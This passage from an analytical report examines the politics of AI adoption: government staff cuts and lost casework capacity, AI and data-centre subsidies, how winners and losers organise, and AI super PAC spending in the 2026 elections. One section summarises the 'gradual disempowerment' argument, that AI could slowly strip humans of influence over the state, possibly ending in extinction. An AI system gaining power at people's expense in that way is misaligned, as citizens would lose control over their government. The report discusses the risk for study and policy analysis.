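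A real office could recover faster by rehiring retired caseworkers, borrowing staff from elsewhere, simplifying the rules or paying provisional benefits while people waited. Recruits could also take on easy cases before they finished training, perhaps with help from a different AI tool. But even if these measures halved the recovery time, the office would still face more than two years of delays. A minister who learns this will probably prefer to repair the automated system. Human handling can then stop being a realistic option even though no one decided to abolish it.

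Loss of capacity can also turn people against automation, because an office that cannot catch errors will eventually make some large and visible ones. But the office could not quickly bring back its caseworkers, so opponents might win a better system or compensation first.

### What has happened to public jobs so far

The most detailed evidence on AI and government employment covers US federal agencies from early 2019 to late 2024. *AI adoption in bureaucracies* (Pieroni and Rossello Roig, 2026) combines quarterly staff records with a score for each occupation's exposure to AI, based on how closely its tasks match what AI can do. An agency's exposure is the average score of its staff. Occupation scores are fixed in the data, so an agency's exposure rises only if its mix of jobs shifts towards higher-scoring occupations.

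Pieroni and Rossello Roig found that a rise of 0.10 in an agency's exposure went with a fall of about 2 percentage points in the share of routine staff, such as clerks and manual workers. The share of experts, meaning professional and technical staff, rose by about the same amount. The expert result was stronger for professionals with at least ten years' service, but it reversed when experts were defined as the best-paid quarter of staff.

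These figures do not measure what AI did to anyone's job. An agency that replaces clerks with analysts can raise its exposure score and lower its routine share without using any AI. Pieroni and Rossello Roig used separate sources to classify occupations and to score their exposure, which reduces the overlap between the two measures, and they claim only an association. Most of the study period also predates federal agencies' wide access to chatbots. The study does show that the clerical workforce was already declining relative to professionals. If AI speeds this up, the remaining staff will increasingly be those whose work it assists, and they will have less reason to oppose it than the clerks did.

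Pieroni and Rossello Roig described the pattern in their data as reallocation rather than displacement, and attributed it partly to rules that protect civil servants from dismissal. Their data end just before a much larger change in 2025, when about 300,000 federal employees left after Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency tried to shrink the workforce, as implied by Bloomberg's calculations in The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026). These departures suggest that a determined government can get around such rules.

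Several governments have since cited AI as a reason to employ fewer people:

- **Netherlands:** The planned cut is about 15 percent of the civil service. Police and defence are exempt, but staffing in some departments could fall by 45 or even 60 percent.
- **New Zealand:** The government plans to cut 8,700 full-time posts over three years, from a core public service of about 64,000. Ministers have talked a great deal about AI, but an opinion column, the Otago Daily Times' *Evidence needed when AI replaces jobs*, points out that they have given little detail on how it would do the work.
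- **Finland:** The finance ministry's top official, Juha Majanen, said the country would automate the operations of its whole public sector, which employs about 700,000 people, by 2031. According to MTV Uutiset's *"Painajaisuni" vain vuosien päässä*, he expects most of the reductions to come through retirement, though some people will lose their jobs.

Governments often fail to carry out plans like these. Dutch cabinets had promised a smaller civil service before, yet it grew by 41 percent between 2018 and 2025. In the first half of 2025 it gained 3,934 full-time posts, according to questions published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Marieke Blom, chief economist of the bank ING, told Bloomberg that earlier Dutch cuts had been followed by more hiring. That record suggests that governments can rebuild their headcount, but it does not show that they can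 rebuild a particular skill. An agency that loses 700 caseworkers and later hires 700 policy advisers regains its size but not the caseworkers' skills.

The gains governments have measured are also much smaller than the cuts they plan. France tested an AI assistant for ten months and found that it reduced the time staff spent on writing tasks by about 12 percent and on summarising documents by 16 percent. These tasks are only some of what civil servants do, though newer systems may do better. Meanwhile, citizens have begun using AI to produce complaints, court claims and other requests. The Straits Times reports that Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School in Berlin and his co-authors documented 84 cases in 11 countries of surges in such requests, which they call "agentic flooding". An agency facing a surge might rehire staff to respond, but one that has already budgeted for the savings from cutting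 staff has a strong reason to automate the responses too.

### Does a state still serve people it no longer needs?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think replacing public staff could have much larger consequences than the loss of a lobby. Their title refers to humans slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over work and judgement, without any sudden takeover by machines. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because citizens can vote and protest, and partly because states need them to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and obey the law without constant force. They suspect that this need matters more than elections, although people rarely notice it because no state has ever been without it.

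Part of the historical evidence comes from Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they depended on their people. A state that wanted a productive economy and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. By contrast, rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxes, need their citizens' consent less and can buy the loyalty of important groups.

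Public employees carry out the state's decisions and sometimes refuse to. Officials use discretion in applying the law, and soldiers and police can disobey orders. Kulveit and colleagues observe that an AI system under reliable control would not build its own power base or object on grounds of conscience, which makes AI attractive to a government that wants obedience. The Social Security officials whom Derthick studied had such a power base and used it to get more for citizens.

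The path from here to a state that ignores its people is long and uncertain. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to propose, draft and interpret laws. If most income came from AI and the state taxed that income, the government would lose less by neglecting its people's education or health. Kulveit and colleagues also describe states that treat people as a nuisance, and they think this process could end in human extinction. They support this with arguments and historical comparisons but no measurements.

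Current staff cuts affect only one link in the chain. A caseworker who loses her job and finds another still pays taxes, and a government could live mainly on AI profits only after an enormous change in the whole economy. The Dutch and Finnish governments are both short of workers, and both say they are automating to keep serving the public. In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch government said that staff were scarce and that it wanted to free them for sectors with the worst shortages. Majanen argued that an ageing Finland with a weak economy could not keep its welfare promises without AI.

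Voters would also keep their power to remove a government. Pensioners are good evidence that this can be enough, since most do no paid work yet defended Social Security better than working people have defended many of their own benefits. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, so a country with established institutions can grow rich from oil and still answer to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that both the United States and Norway still depended on workers, who expect to draw pensions themselves. That is true, so no existing case can settle whether the vote is enough when a state no longer depends on workers.

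Elections protect the way an agency handles claims less well than they protect the amount of a benefit. A voter chooses a party for many reasons at once, and may not know whether a person or a program refused her neighbour's application. The amount of a benefit is easier to trace, so voters are more likely to defend it than to defend having a person decide claims.

### Unions and the timing of resistance

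Unions can fight for that human role directly, and New Zealand's largest public sector union, the Public Service Association (PSA), has started to. In June 2026 it criticised a new law that it said opened the way to automated welfare decisions (PSA, 2026). It also accused the government of cutting IT teams just when the public service needed them, which would weaken the state's ability to check what it buys. The union welcomed AI that makes staff more productive, but objected to using it as an excuse for dismissals. Unexpected support came from the Maxim Institute, a conservative think tank, whose report recommended that AI should support human judgement in decisions that affect people's rights.

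Under New Zealand law, employers must share relevant information with staff and listen to them before deciding on redundancies. A court can examine the employer's reasons afterwards, but staff cannot veto a genuine redundancy. A union agreement could go further by setting a minimum number of staff. Cuts made by not replacing retirees are harder to contest, because nobody is dismissed and no dispute draws attention to the lost posts. If Finland makes most of its cuts this way, its unions may have few obvious occasions to fight them.

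In Pieroni and Rossello Roig's model of AI adoption, a politician sets limits on AI and staffing, and an agency director then chooses how many people to employ and how much AI to use. If the director is free to cut routine staff, more AI means fewer of them. Once their number reaches an agreed minimum, the agency can gain from further AI only by using it to help its experts. A minimum staffing level therefore protects the people who catch errors while the technology is still unreliable.

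The politician in the model weighs the benefits of AI against its costs:

*U* = *βQ* − *γC* − *R*(*A*) − *L*(Δ*N*)

Here *Q* is the quality and quantity of the service, *C* is its cost, *A* is the amount of AI, and Δ*N* is the change in the number of staff. The weights *β* and *γ* measure how much the politician cares about service and cost. *R* is the resistance of unions, professional bodies and civil liberties groups, and *L* is the political damage from visible changes in staffing. Pieroni and Rossello Roig assume that resistance grows at an increasing rate as AI spreads.

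Policy feedback theory gives a reason to doubt that assumption, because resistance also depends on how many people are left to resist. Suppose, for illustration, that resistance equals the amount of AI multiplied by the number of caseworkers. An office with 1 unit of AI and 1,000 caseworkers faces resistance of 1,000. If it doubles its AI and cuts to 300 caseworkers, resistance falls to 600. Unions with members elsewhere and civil liberties groups would soften this effect, since their strength doesn't depend on one office. But if staff are the main opponents, each large cut makes the next one easier to win.

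A union that waits until the system works well will therefore bargain from a weaker position, but one that bargains early can still sign away the protection. Pieroni and Rossello Roig suggest lowering the staffing minimum as an agency completes successful AI projects. If each success lowered it by about 18 percent, six successes would reduce a minimum of 1,000 to about 300, the staffing level in the earlier example. They also propose protecting the tasks people do to oversee the system rather than whole occupations. That would help applicants more, provided the agreement also kept enough people who could do the work by hand.

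Job guarantees can also make automation easier to accept, since resistance in the model falls when staff no longer fear for their jobs. Caseworkers with secure posts might agree to let the system decide more, so a union could fully protect its members while applicants no longer had a person deciding their cases. The French government has said it will not accept AI that replaces civil servants or dehumanises citizens' dealings with the state. This promise is broader because it covers human contact as well as jobs, but a government statement is much easier to abandon than a signed agreement.

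Officials might resist even without a union, because a smaller staff usually means a smaller budget and less influence. In the model, the director's standing depends on the number of staff plus *θ* × *A*, where *θ* measures how strongly AI counts as a reason to fund the agency. If *θ* is zero, a director who replaces people with software loses standing and so has good reason to delay, but if *θ* is high, the director can do so and stay just as powerful. Governments that reward agencies for modernising raise *θ*, which weakens one source of resistance to delegation inside agencies.

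Pentagon staff delayed the removal of Claude, which shows that officials will resist an order that disrupts their work, but in that case they were defending an AI system. Majanen said he felt as if he were in a nightmare when he realised last winter how many people AI might replace, yet he still thinks Finland has to go ahead. The officials with the most to lose are usually caseworkers and clerks, who have little say in whether the system expands, while senior officials can regret the cuts and keep their own jobs.

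## Subsidies for adopting AI and who comes to depend on them

Governments also pay people outside government to use AI or to build the infrastructure it runs on. These subsidies can give thousands of firms a reason to care about the next budget, whereas a purchase ties one agency to its suppliers. If the subsidies ended, some of these firms would be little affected, while others would lose part of an investment they had already made.

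### How a subsidy gains defenders

Suppose a government spends $100 million a year on an AI subsidy that goes to 50 firms and comes from 50 million taxpayers. Each firm gets $2 million and each taxpayer pays $2. A firm can justify hiring a lobbyist to protect its $2 million, but a taxpayer has little reason to spend an afternoon opposing the subsidy to save $2. The economist Mancur Olson used this kind of reasoning in 1965 to explain why small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little.

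Investment widens the gap because firms plan around the subsidy. For example, a logistics firm might be able to rebuild its warehouses around an AI system for $10 million. The system would save it $0.8 million a year for ten years, which doesn't cover the cost. If the government offers the firm another $0.4 million a year for as long as it uses the system, the firm expects $12 million in savings and subsidies over ten years, ignoring interest, and goes ahead.

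Before the firm spent anything, the subsidy was worth $2 million to it, because without the subsidy it could have turned down the project and given up only that much profit. Once it has spent $10 million rebuilding its warehouses, it cannot get that money back, and ending the subsidy would cost it the $4 million still to come. The firm now has twice as much to lose, and so twice the reason to lobby, although the subsidy hasn't changed. If the government stopped paying after four years, the firm would end up $0.4 million worse off than if it had never started.

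A single $4 million grant at the start would have paid for the same warehouses, but the firm would have had no future subsidy to lose. It might ask for another grant, but that is a weaker claim than asking the government to keep a promise.

Recipients also differ in how much they need the money and how well they can fight for it.

| Recipient | What it gains | What it loses if the subsidy ends |
|---|---|---|
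| Firms that adopt AI | Cheaper software, equipment and training | Little after a one-off grant, more if payments are annual |
| Consultants who install it | Fees for choosing and connecting systems | New projects, unless another scheme replaces them |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | Customers who would have bought later or not at all | Usually a small share of their sales |
| Regions that host data centres | Building work, some permanent jobs, local taxes | Future projects, since existing buildings stay |

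Sellers and consultants may gain more from a subsidy than the firm that applies for it. If the government pays 80 percent of a bill, the buyer has little reason to bargain and the seller can charge more. Consultants do well from complicated schemes with frequent new rounds, because each round brings clients who need help. The large cloud companies have the most lobbyists but don't depend on any particular scheme, while small firms that could not afford AI without a subsidy usually have no lobbyists.

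### Paying firms to adopt AI

South Korea launched its AI vouchers in 2020, and their history shows that subsidies do not always create effective defenders. As OECD's *Korea's AI Voucher Programme* explains, a firm picks an AI product from a supplier on an official register, the two usually apply together, and the government reimburses the supplier. The government covers up to 80 percent of the cost for small and medium-sized firms and 70 percent for larger mid-sized ones, usually capped at 200 million won (about $138,500). Firms can count contributions in kind towards their share, so some pay only 2 to 5 percent of the cost in cash. Projects last about seven months.

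The number of registered suppliers grew from 553 in 2020 to more than 2,000 in 2023, but the budget peaked at 98 billion won in 2022 and fell to 27.6 billion in 2025. This suggests that the growing industry could not protect its own subsidy. For 2026 the ministry planned 25.2 billion won for 130 projects, according to Digital Today, a South Korean technology news site.

The government concluded in late 2023 that the vouchers had largely done their job of creating a market, and it moved money to other AI programmes, including one for large AI models. Poor results do not explain the cut. The Gyeonggi Research Institute found that over several years employment rose by about 6 percentage points more at voucher firms than at others, and sales by about 30 percent more. Firms that apply may be more ambitious than the rest, so some of that growth would probably have happened anyway.

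Most of the suppliers had little reason to defend the programme, because it funded 251 projects in 2023, enough for about one registered supplier in eight. The buyers had even less reason, because their projects ended within a year and they kept what they had bought.

South Korea also offers vouchers for buying and processing data. In 2025, 4,699 companies applied for them, about ten for every place, yet the ministry cut the budget by two-thirds the next year, according to Digital Today. A ministry official blamed the cut on the fund that pays for the vouchers, which relies on contributions from telecoms companies and is shrinking as people give up landlines. The official said the cut might not reflect what the ministry wanted. The thousands of rejected applicants were poorly placed to lobby for the vouchers, because they had never received the benefit and had no reason to know one another.

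The government continued to support the AI industry as a whole. In April 2026 three ministries announced 11 programmes for AI adoption worth 423 billion won, and a new "one-stop" voucher offered 20 projects about 1.3 billion won each. Suppliers and consultants can move from one scheme to the next, as instrument constituencies do, but the smallest firms may not qualify for the new voucher. The larger vouchers will go to fewer recipients, and each will have more reason to defend them.

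Singapore instead lets a business deduct from its taxable income 400 percent of up to S$50,000 of AI spending a year, according to *Annex C-1*, which its Ministry of Finance published with the 2026 budget. At the company tax rate of 17 percent, this saves up to S$34,000 a year, compared with S$8,500 under an ordinary deduction. The benefit covers only the tax years 2027 and 2028, which for most firms means spending in 2026 and 2027. Businesses must subtract any government grant from their spending before they claim, according to *Enterprise Innovation Scheme (EIS)*, a guide from the tax authority, IRAS.

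The deduction helps only firms with taxable profits, because the government did not extend to AI the cash option it offers for other innovation spending. An extra S$25,500 a year is also too little to make most firms organise. Sellers of AI products may care more, especially those whose products the government has approved for subsidy under a separate grant. The budget also promised six months of free premium AI tools to people who take selected courses. They may keep using the tools after the offer ends, as US agencies may with their one-dollar chatbots.

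The European Union's Apply AI strategy, from October 2025, has broader aims and is less directly tied to any one recipient. It covers the public sector and ten industries. Fewer than 14 percent of EU businesses used AI at the time, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Adoption Bet*. The European Commission is drawing €1 billion mainly from existing research and digital programmes and expects governments and companies to add their own money, according to the British trade association techUK. Those programmes run until the end of 2027, so later funding depends on the EU's next long-term budget.

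The Commission will also turn its European Digital Innovation Hubs, which advise small firms on technology, into "Experience Centres for AI", according to The Decoder. The hubs' staff may become the scheme's most reliable defenders, because their pay depends on the next grant, while a bakery that has been advised once can do without a second visit.

| Scheme | Amount | Main condition | End date |
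|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI vouchers | Usually up to 200 million won per project | Buyer uses a registered supplier and pays a share | Annual budget |
| Singapore's AI deduction | 400 percent of up to S$50,000 a year | Business is active in Singapore, with no cash option | Tax year 2028 |
| EU's Apply AI | €1 billion in total | Depends on the EU programme | Current programmes end in 2027 |

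### Tax breaks for data centres

The most expensive subsidies in this group go to the data centres that run AI. About 40 US states exempt data centre operators from sales tax on their equipment. Most of these exemptions were not written for AI, and data centres do plenty of other computing, but the AI boom has made the exemptions far more expensive.

In Texas, the exemption covers servers, cooling systems, generators, software and electricity. According to National Law Review's *Texas Lawmakers File to Repeal the Data Center Sales Tax Exemption*, a data centre qualifies with 100,000 square feet, $200 million of investment over five years and 20 jobs that pay above the local average. It then avoids the state's 6.25 percent sales tax for up to 15 years, or 20 years for a project with $500 million and 40 jobs. An operator that buys $1 billion of equipment saves $62.5 million.

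This resembles the warehouse firm's annual subsidy more than a one-off grant, because operators keep buying electricity and replacing servers. *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the governor's office in Washington State estimated that ending the tax break on replacement servers would raise $60 million a year. Ending what remained for new data centres would raise just over $25 million.

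Early cost estimates were far too low almost everywhere. The figures below come from Bloomberg Tax and, for Ohio, from WOWO's *Ohio lawmakers take another run at ending lucrative data center tax breaks*.

| State | Early figure | Later cost |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | About $100 million a year, forecast | $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025 |
| Texas | $130 million, forecast for 2025 | Over $1 billion in fiscal 2025 |
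| Ohio | About $130 million a year, forecast | Over $1.5 billion in 2025 |
| Georgia | $10 million, cost in 2020 | $625 million a year |
| Illinois | $10 million, cost at the start | $370 million within four years |

Virginia's state auditors estimated that each dollar the state gave up through the exemption produced about $0.48 in other state revenue, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). At that rate, the $1.6 billion exemption cost the state about $830 million net. The state bears that cost while the counties that host data centres collect property taxes from them, so a county can have good reason to defend an exemption that loses the state money.

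Companies began lobbying for these exemptions before they existed, so the exemptions can't have caused that lobbying. In Wisconsin, 15 organisations, including utilities and Microsoft, hired 59 lobbyists to push for the exemption that passed in 2023, according to Isthmus' *How Wisconsin's data center tax break came to be*. Two of the lobbyists were former Republican speakers of the state Assembly, and another had led the Democrats in the state Senate. At most, the exemption gave an already organised industry something more to protect.

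The Data Center Coalition, a trade group for large technology companies, told Texas senators that repealing the sales tax exemption for data centres would endanger the state's position as the top market for new construction. It commissioned a study that found data centres paid $3.2 billion in other state and local taxes in 2024. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, denies that the exemptions are subsidies. Many economists agree that a sales tax should fall on final customers, because companies taxed on their equipment raise their prices and customers then pay tax on tax. But Texas taxes much of the equipment that other businesses buy, so an exemption for data centres still favours one industry.

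Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, and Democrats in the state's House of Delegates argued that ending the exemption before it expires in 2035 would break a promise and hurt the state's reputation with businesses, according to The Franklin News-Post. Democrats in the state Senate wanted to repeal it, and the dispute held up the budget for four months. In June 2026 the two sides agreed to keep the exemption and add a tax on the electricity data centres use. For two years, the tax should raise $600 million a year, a little over a third of what the exemption cost in 2025.

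Elsewhere the industry has quickly lost political support, partly because residents oppose new data centres. Both main candidates for governor of Wisconsin in November 2026 supported repealing the subsidy, though both had been promoting data centres a year earlier. On the first day that Texas lawmakers could file bills for their 2027 session, 23 of the state's 31 senators signed a repeal bill by Joan Huffman, a Republican. Texas first estimated the subsidy's cost at $14.6 million for two years, and the latest projection is $3.3 billion. "That is not what the Legislature voted for," Huffman said in FOX 26 Houston's *Texas State Senator Joan Huffman files legislation*.

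The industry's success made the exemption vulnerable because each new data centre adds to its cost. Texas has certified 138 data centres, 59 of them in 2026. Auditors have checked 20 and found that six did not meet the law's requirements. The exemption also has few beneficiaries. A $500 million project needs to create only 40 jobs, and if the operator spent all that money on taxable equipment, the exemption would be worth about $780,000 per job.

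Existing recipients may still keep their exemptions. A Texas House bill would let the 138 data centres use theirs until the terms run out, while Huffman's would end them at once. An Ohio bill would also spare existing agreements. Sparing existing recipients can divide the industry, since operators that keep their exemptions gain an advantage over later rivals. But the largest companies plan to keep building and would lose the exemption on their new sites.

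Some in the industry might give up the tax break for something they value more. Ohio state senator George Lang suggested ending it in exchange for a ban on local moratoriums that block data centre construction. If companies took that deal, the state would save money and the industry could expand.

### What parties want from AI adoption

Support for a particular subsidy can collapse while support for AI adoption stays strong. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find the 5,317 that connected AI with work and to sort them by how speakers described AI and what they wanted governments to do. The model had no information about the speakers' parties, and its choice of relevant speeches matched a human coder's in 97.8 percent of a test sample.

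Investment in AI and help with adopting it made up 55.2 percent of the responses speakers proposed, regulation and restriction 21.8 percent, training 20.6 percent, and compensation for workers who lose out only 2.3 percent. Conservative, liberal, Christian democratic and radical-right parties mostly presented AI as an opportunity and wanted to promote it. Social democrats saw threats and opportunities about equally but leaned towards adoption. Greens were evenly split between adoption and regulation, and only the radical left consistently put restrictions first.

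Adoption subsidies therefore have potential defenders in most party families, and a change of government is unlikely to end them all. Conditions on how employers use AI have fewer advocates. Copyright and the creative industries made up 36.1 percent of the regulation category, while rules on algorithmic management, platform work and human oversight made up 13 percent, or roughly 3 percent of all responses. Speeches on AI in policing or welfare might include more about human oversight, but the study excluded speeches with no link to work.

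Governing parties were somewhat more favourable to AI adoption than opposition parties after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for party family, country and year. Policy feedback would predict this, since ministers have programmes to defend. But ministers are also held responsible for economic growth, which could also explain the pattern, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. It also measures what politicians say about AI, which may differ from how they vote on funding it.

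### What happened to energy subsidies

Energy policy has a longer record of governments using subsidies and mandates to build an industry that would then defend those policies. In 2003 the European Union began promoting biofuels, made from crops such as rapeseed and wheat, by setting targets for their share of transport fuel. Governments expected lower emissions, less imported oil and a new market for farmers. These aims explain the broad early coalition that Skogstad found. In 2009 the EU set a binding target of 10 percent renewable energy in transport by 2020.

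Then researchers and campaigners drew attention to indirect land-use change. When farmers in one place grow fuel instead of food, farmers elsewhere may clear forest to grow the missing food, which can cancel much of the emissions savings. Environmental groups turned against crop-based biofuels, and in 2015 the EU limited how much they could count towards the target. Manufacturers had built plants and farmers had found buyers, so both kept defending the policy, which helps explain why it survived.

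Supporters of AI adoption are similarly mixed. A finance minister may back subsidies to raise productivity, a union because it expects training and better jobs, and a supplier to increase its sales. If AI led to large job losses or public failures, the union could leave the coalition, as the environmental groups did, but the supplier would have little reason to.

American states tried to create a market for clean energy by requiring utilities to buy a rising share of their power from renewable sources such as wind and sun. Supporters expected the new wind and solar companies to become strong enough to protect the laws, but in some states the companies did not. Ohio froze its requirements in 2014 and cut them back sharply in 2019, and Kansas turned its requirement into a voluntary goal in 2015.

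Utilities and fossil fuel companies had underestimated these laws in what Stokes calls the "fog of enactment". Once they understood the laws better, they lobbied legislators, went to court, tried to change public opinion and supported challengers to politicians who opposed them. They had decades of political experience, while the renewable industry was new. In Kansas, wind companies accepted the weaker law as part of a deal that removed the threat of a new tax. They already had their wind farms, so the tax worried them more than losing the mandate. Similarly, a data centre company might care more about planning permission than sales tax.

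An AI subsidy is less likely to face an opponent of that kind. No established industry loses its market when a small manufacturer buys a chatbot, and most of the large technology companies benefit from the subsidy. Unions and copyright owners may object to some uses of AI, but few have a direct interest in whether the tax code favours it. The most serious opponent is probably the treasury, as it was in South Korea.

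The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 came closest to a deliberate test of policy feedback. It offered tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars, home improvements and factories making green technology. Democrats passed it without a single Republican vote, but many supporters expected it to survive a Republican government because companies would build in Republican areas. Companies did build there, and by some counts about 80 percent of the announced investment went to Republican districts.

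In March 2025, 21 House Republicans asked their colleagues to protect the energy credits. Most of them still voted that July for President Trump's tax and spending law, which ended the credits for electric cars within three months and those for home improvements at the end of the year. To qualify for credits, wind and solar projects had to start construction by July 4, 2026, or be running by the end of 2027. The law was less restrictive for nuclear power, batteries and much of the factory credit.

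Several things weakened the expected defence. Republicans needed money to extend the 2017 tax cuts, which mattered more to most of them than any factory. The law that extended them also let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment at once, so many firms that lost one benefit gained another. Some factories had not opened, so the workers who might have defended them had not been hired. Polls found that most voters had heard little or nothing about the act, and those who noticed a new factory could more easily credit the company whose name was on it than the act.

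Widespread use did little to protect the credits either. About 3.4 million households claimed the home energy credits for 2023, but a family that had already bought its heat pump had nothing to lose from their repeal. Wind and solar developers still had projects under way, and Republican senators from states with a lot of wind power won them the extra year to start construction. The credits therefore influenced later politics enough to change the timetable for repeal but not enough to stop it.

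### Which AI subsidies would last

An AI subsidy is most likely to keep its defenders if it pays them every year for something expensive that they have already built. Data centre exemptions do this, but South Korea's vouchers and Singapore's small deduction do not. If payments rise with every new project and have no ceiling, however, the growing cost may create opponents faster than the subsidy gains supporters. A fixed budget for the whole scheme would make this less likely, but it would also leave fewer recipients to defend the scheme.

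Defenders also need a reason to act and the means to do so. Those most likely to have both are organisations in the middle, such as specialist installers, smaller data centre developers, publicly funded advice centres and counties that rely on data centre taxes. A county that has hired teachers with that revenue can't easily do without it. Support from several parties helps too, since the Inflation Reduction Act was vulnerable from the start because only one party backed it. But the Texas case suggests that both parties can abandon a subsidy once its cost becomes embarrassing.

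Early payments would probably lose out to other priorities if voters could not trace them to a policy and the promised jobs had not yet appeared. Governments can also write an end date into the law, so that recipients must win a new vote to keep the payments instead of merely blocking repeal.

Ending a subsidy does not remove the interests it helped to create. The logistics firm would keep its AI system without the $0.4 million a year, because it has already paid for the warehouses and still saves $0.8 million a year. Suppose the government later proposed that a person must check each of the system's decisions about workers' shifts. This would cost the firm $0.3 million a year, or $3 million over ten years, so the firm would have a strong reason to oppose the rule. Without the subsidy, it would not have built the system and would have had no stake in the rule.

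## How winners and losers of AI policy organise

A rule requiring a person to check each decision made by the logistics firm's system would cost the firm $3 million over ten years. The firm therefore has a reason to fight the rule, but reading the bill, hiring a lawyer and finding allies in the legislature also cost money. If the firm succeeds, every other firm with a similar system benefits, including those that did nothing, so each would rather let the others pay.

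### Who pays to organise

Some members of a group have so much at stake that they will pay for everyone. Suppose a policy is worth *V* to a whole industry and one member would get a share *s* of that. A campaign costing *C* would raise the chance of winning the policy by *p*. The member gains by paying for the whole campaign alone when

*s* × *V* × *p* > *C*

Suppose an investor owns 5 percent of an AI industry that would gain $100 billion from light regulation, and a $50 million campaign would raise the chance of getting it by 2 percentage points. The campaign's expected gain is $2 billion for the industry and $100 million for the investor, who could pay for all of it and still expect to make $50 million. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged" because it doesn't have to persuade anyone else to contribute.

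The logistics firm is in a weaker position. If 1,000 firms would each lose $3 million under the rule, and a $20 million campaign would raise the chance of stopping it by 10 percentage points, the firms together expect to gain $300 million. Each firm expects to gain only $300,000, so none will run the campaign alone. Firms that adopt AI will probably act through a trade association they already belong to, or leave the campaign to their suppliers.

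People who lose from a policy usually have the same problem and less money. Suppose a data centre would add $200 a year to the electricity bills of 10,000 households for ten years, or $20 million in all. If a $50,000 campaign would raise the chance of stopping it by 30 percentage points, the expected saving is $6 million, or $600 per household. Funding the campaign would take at least 84 households, even if each gave its full $600. If every household contributed, each would need to give only $5, but someone would need a way to ask them all. A church or an earlier campaign against a quarry can provide one.

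When an agency's AI system wrongly refuses applicants, each may lose far more than $2,000. They are still harder to organise than the town, because they don't know one another and few can trace the refusal to software. Neighbours of a data centre, by contrast, can see the building and know which council has to approve it.

### When losses turn into opposition

Jacobs and Weaver expected self-undermining feedback to arise in three ways. A policy can unexpectedly hurt groups that are already organised, as state clean energy laws hurt American utilities. Politicians can draw attention to what voters stand to lose, and people tend to mind a loss more than they welcome an equal gain. Opponents can also propose alternatives that nobody considered when the policy began.

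The political scientist Eric Patashnik uses "policy backlash" to mean a strong adverse reaction against a line of policy. In *Limiting Policy Backlash*, he explains that backlash can weaken a policy's supporters before the next round of politics even if it doesn't reverse the policy. Material losses can set it off, but so can a belief that a policy disrespects a group's values. In *Countermobilization*, Patashnik (2023) adds that governments also provoke backlash by overreaching.

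Backlash against a policy can start before it causes any losses. In February 2023 a German tabloid leaked a draft law to phase out fossil-fuel heating, which would have imposed high upfront costs on many homeowners. The opposition parties campaigned against it, and the government passed a weaker version.

Patashnik's definition covers much ordinary politics, since people facing large losses nearly always have some reason to fight. A protest against one AI system or one building matters more for policy feedback if the protesters are still organised at the next decision.

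### The committees of 2026

The US elections of November 3, 2026 were the first in which AI companies and their investors spent heavily to influence which lawmakers would regulate them. They mostly used super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they act independently of candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest network, launched in August 2025. It had received about $125.8 million by October 29, 2026, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* (2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, gave $50 million, and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. These five donors provided more than 99 percent of the money, so the network closely matches Olson's privileged group. The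 network wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

Public First, which favours tighter rules, launched some months later to counter it. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action. By September the nonprofit had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network another $1 million.

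Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its donation on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The condition may limit election spending less than it seems to, because a group that receives $20 million for its other work can spend more of its remaining money on elections. Some of that other work will also affect later elections. In July 2026, Public First Action started a $15 million project to win Republicans and other conservatives over to AI safeguards, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

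Meta concentrated on the states. It set up the American Technology Excellence Project, a political committee, in September 2025, as it faced a growing number of state AI bills (PYMNTS, 2025). Brian Baker, the Republican strategist in charge, told Quartz (2025) that the country needed state legislators who would "champion our tech future". Meta eventually put $65 million into four committees. They supported candidates of both parties, especially in states that were considering AI laws or a halt to data centre construction, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026).

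The Los Angeles Times (2026) found that advertisements from the OpenAI-linked and Anthropic-linked networks mostly avoided AI, so few voters could have learned much about it from them. One network praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies, and the other told Utah Republicans that President Trump trusted their congresswoman. The two networks also generally stayed out of each other's races. They aimed their spending partly at other politicians. Molly White, a researcher who tracks the industry's political money, told NPR that the winning side would use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates" (WUWM, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

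### One primary in New York

The two networks opposed each other in the Democratic primary for an open seat in New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act, entered the race in October 2025. The act, which the governor signed that December, requires large AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents promptly.

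Leading the Future attacked Bores through one of its committees. Its early advertisements argued that laws like his would create a confusing patchwork of state rules, and others brought up the help he once received from Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster. Public First promoted the RAISE Act as the reason to elect him. According to Sledge's analysis of federal records, the two networks spent $21.3 million on this race, or 42 percent of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Later press figures give a slightly higher total, with more than $8.1 million spent against Bores and about $15 million for him.

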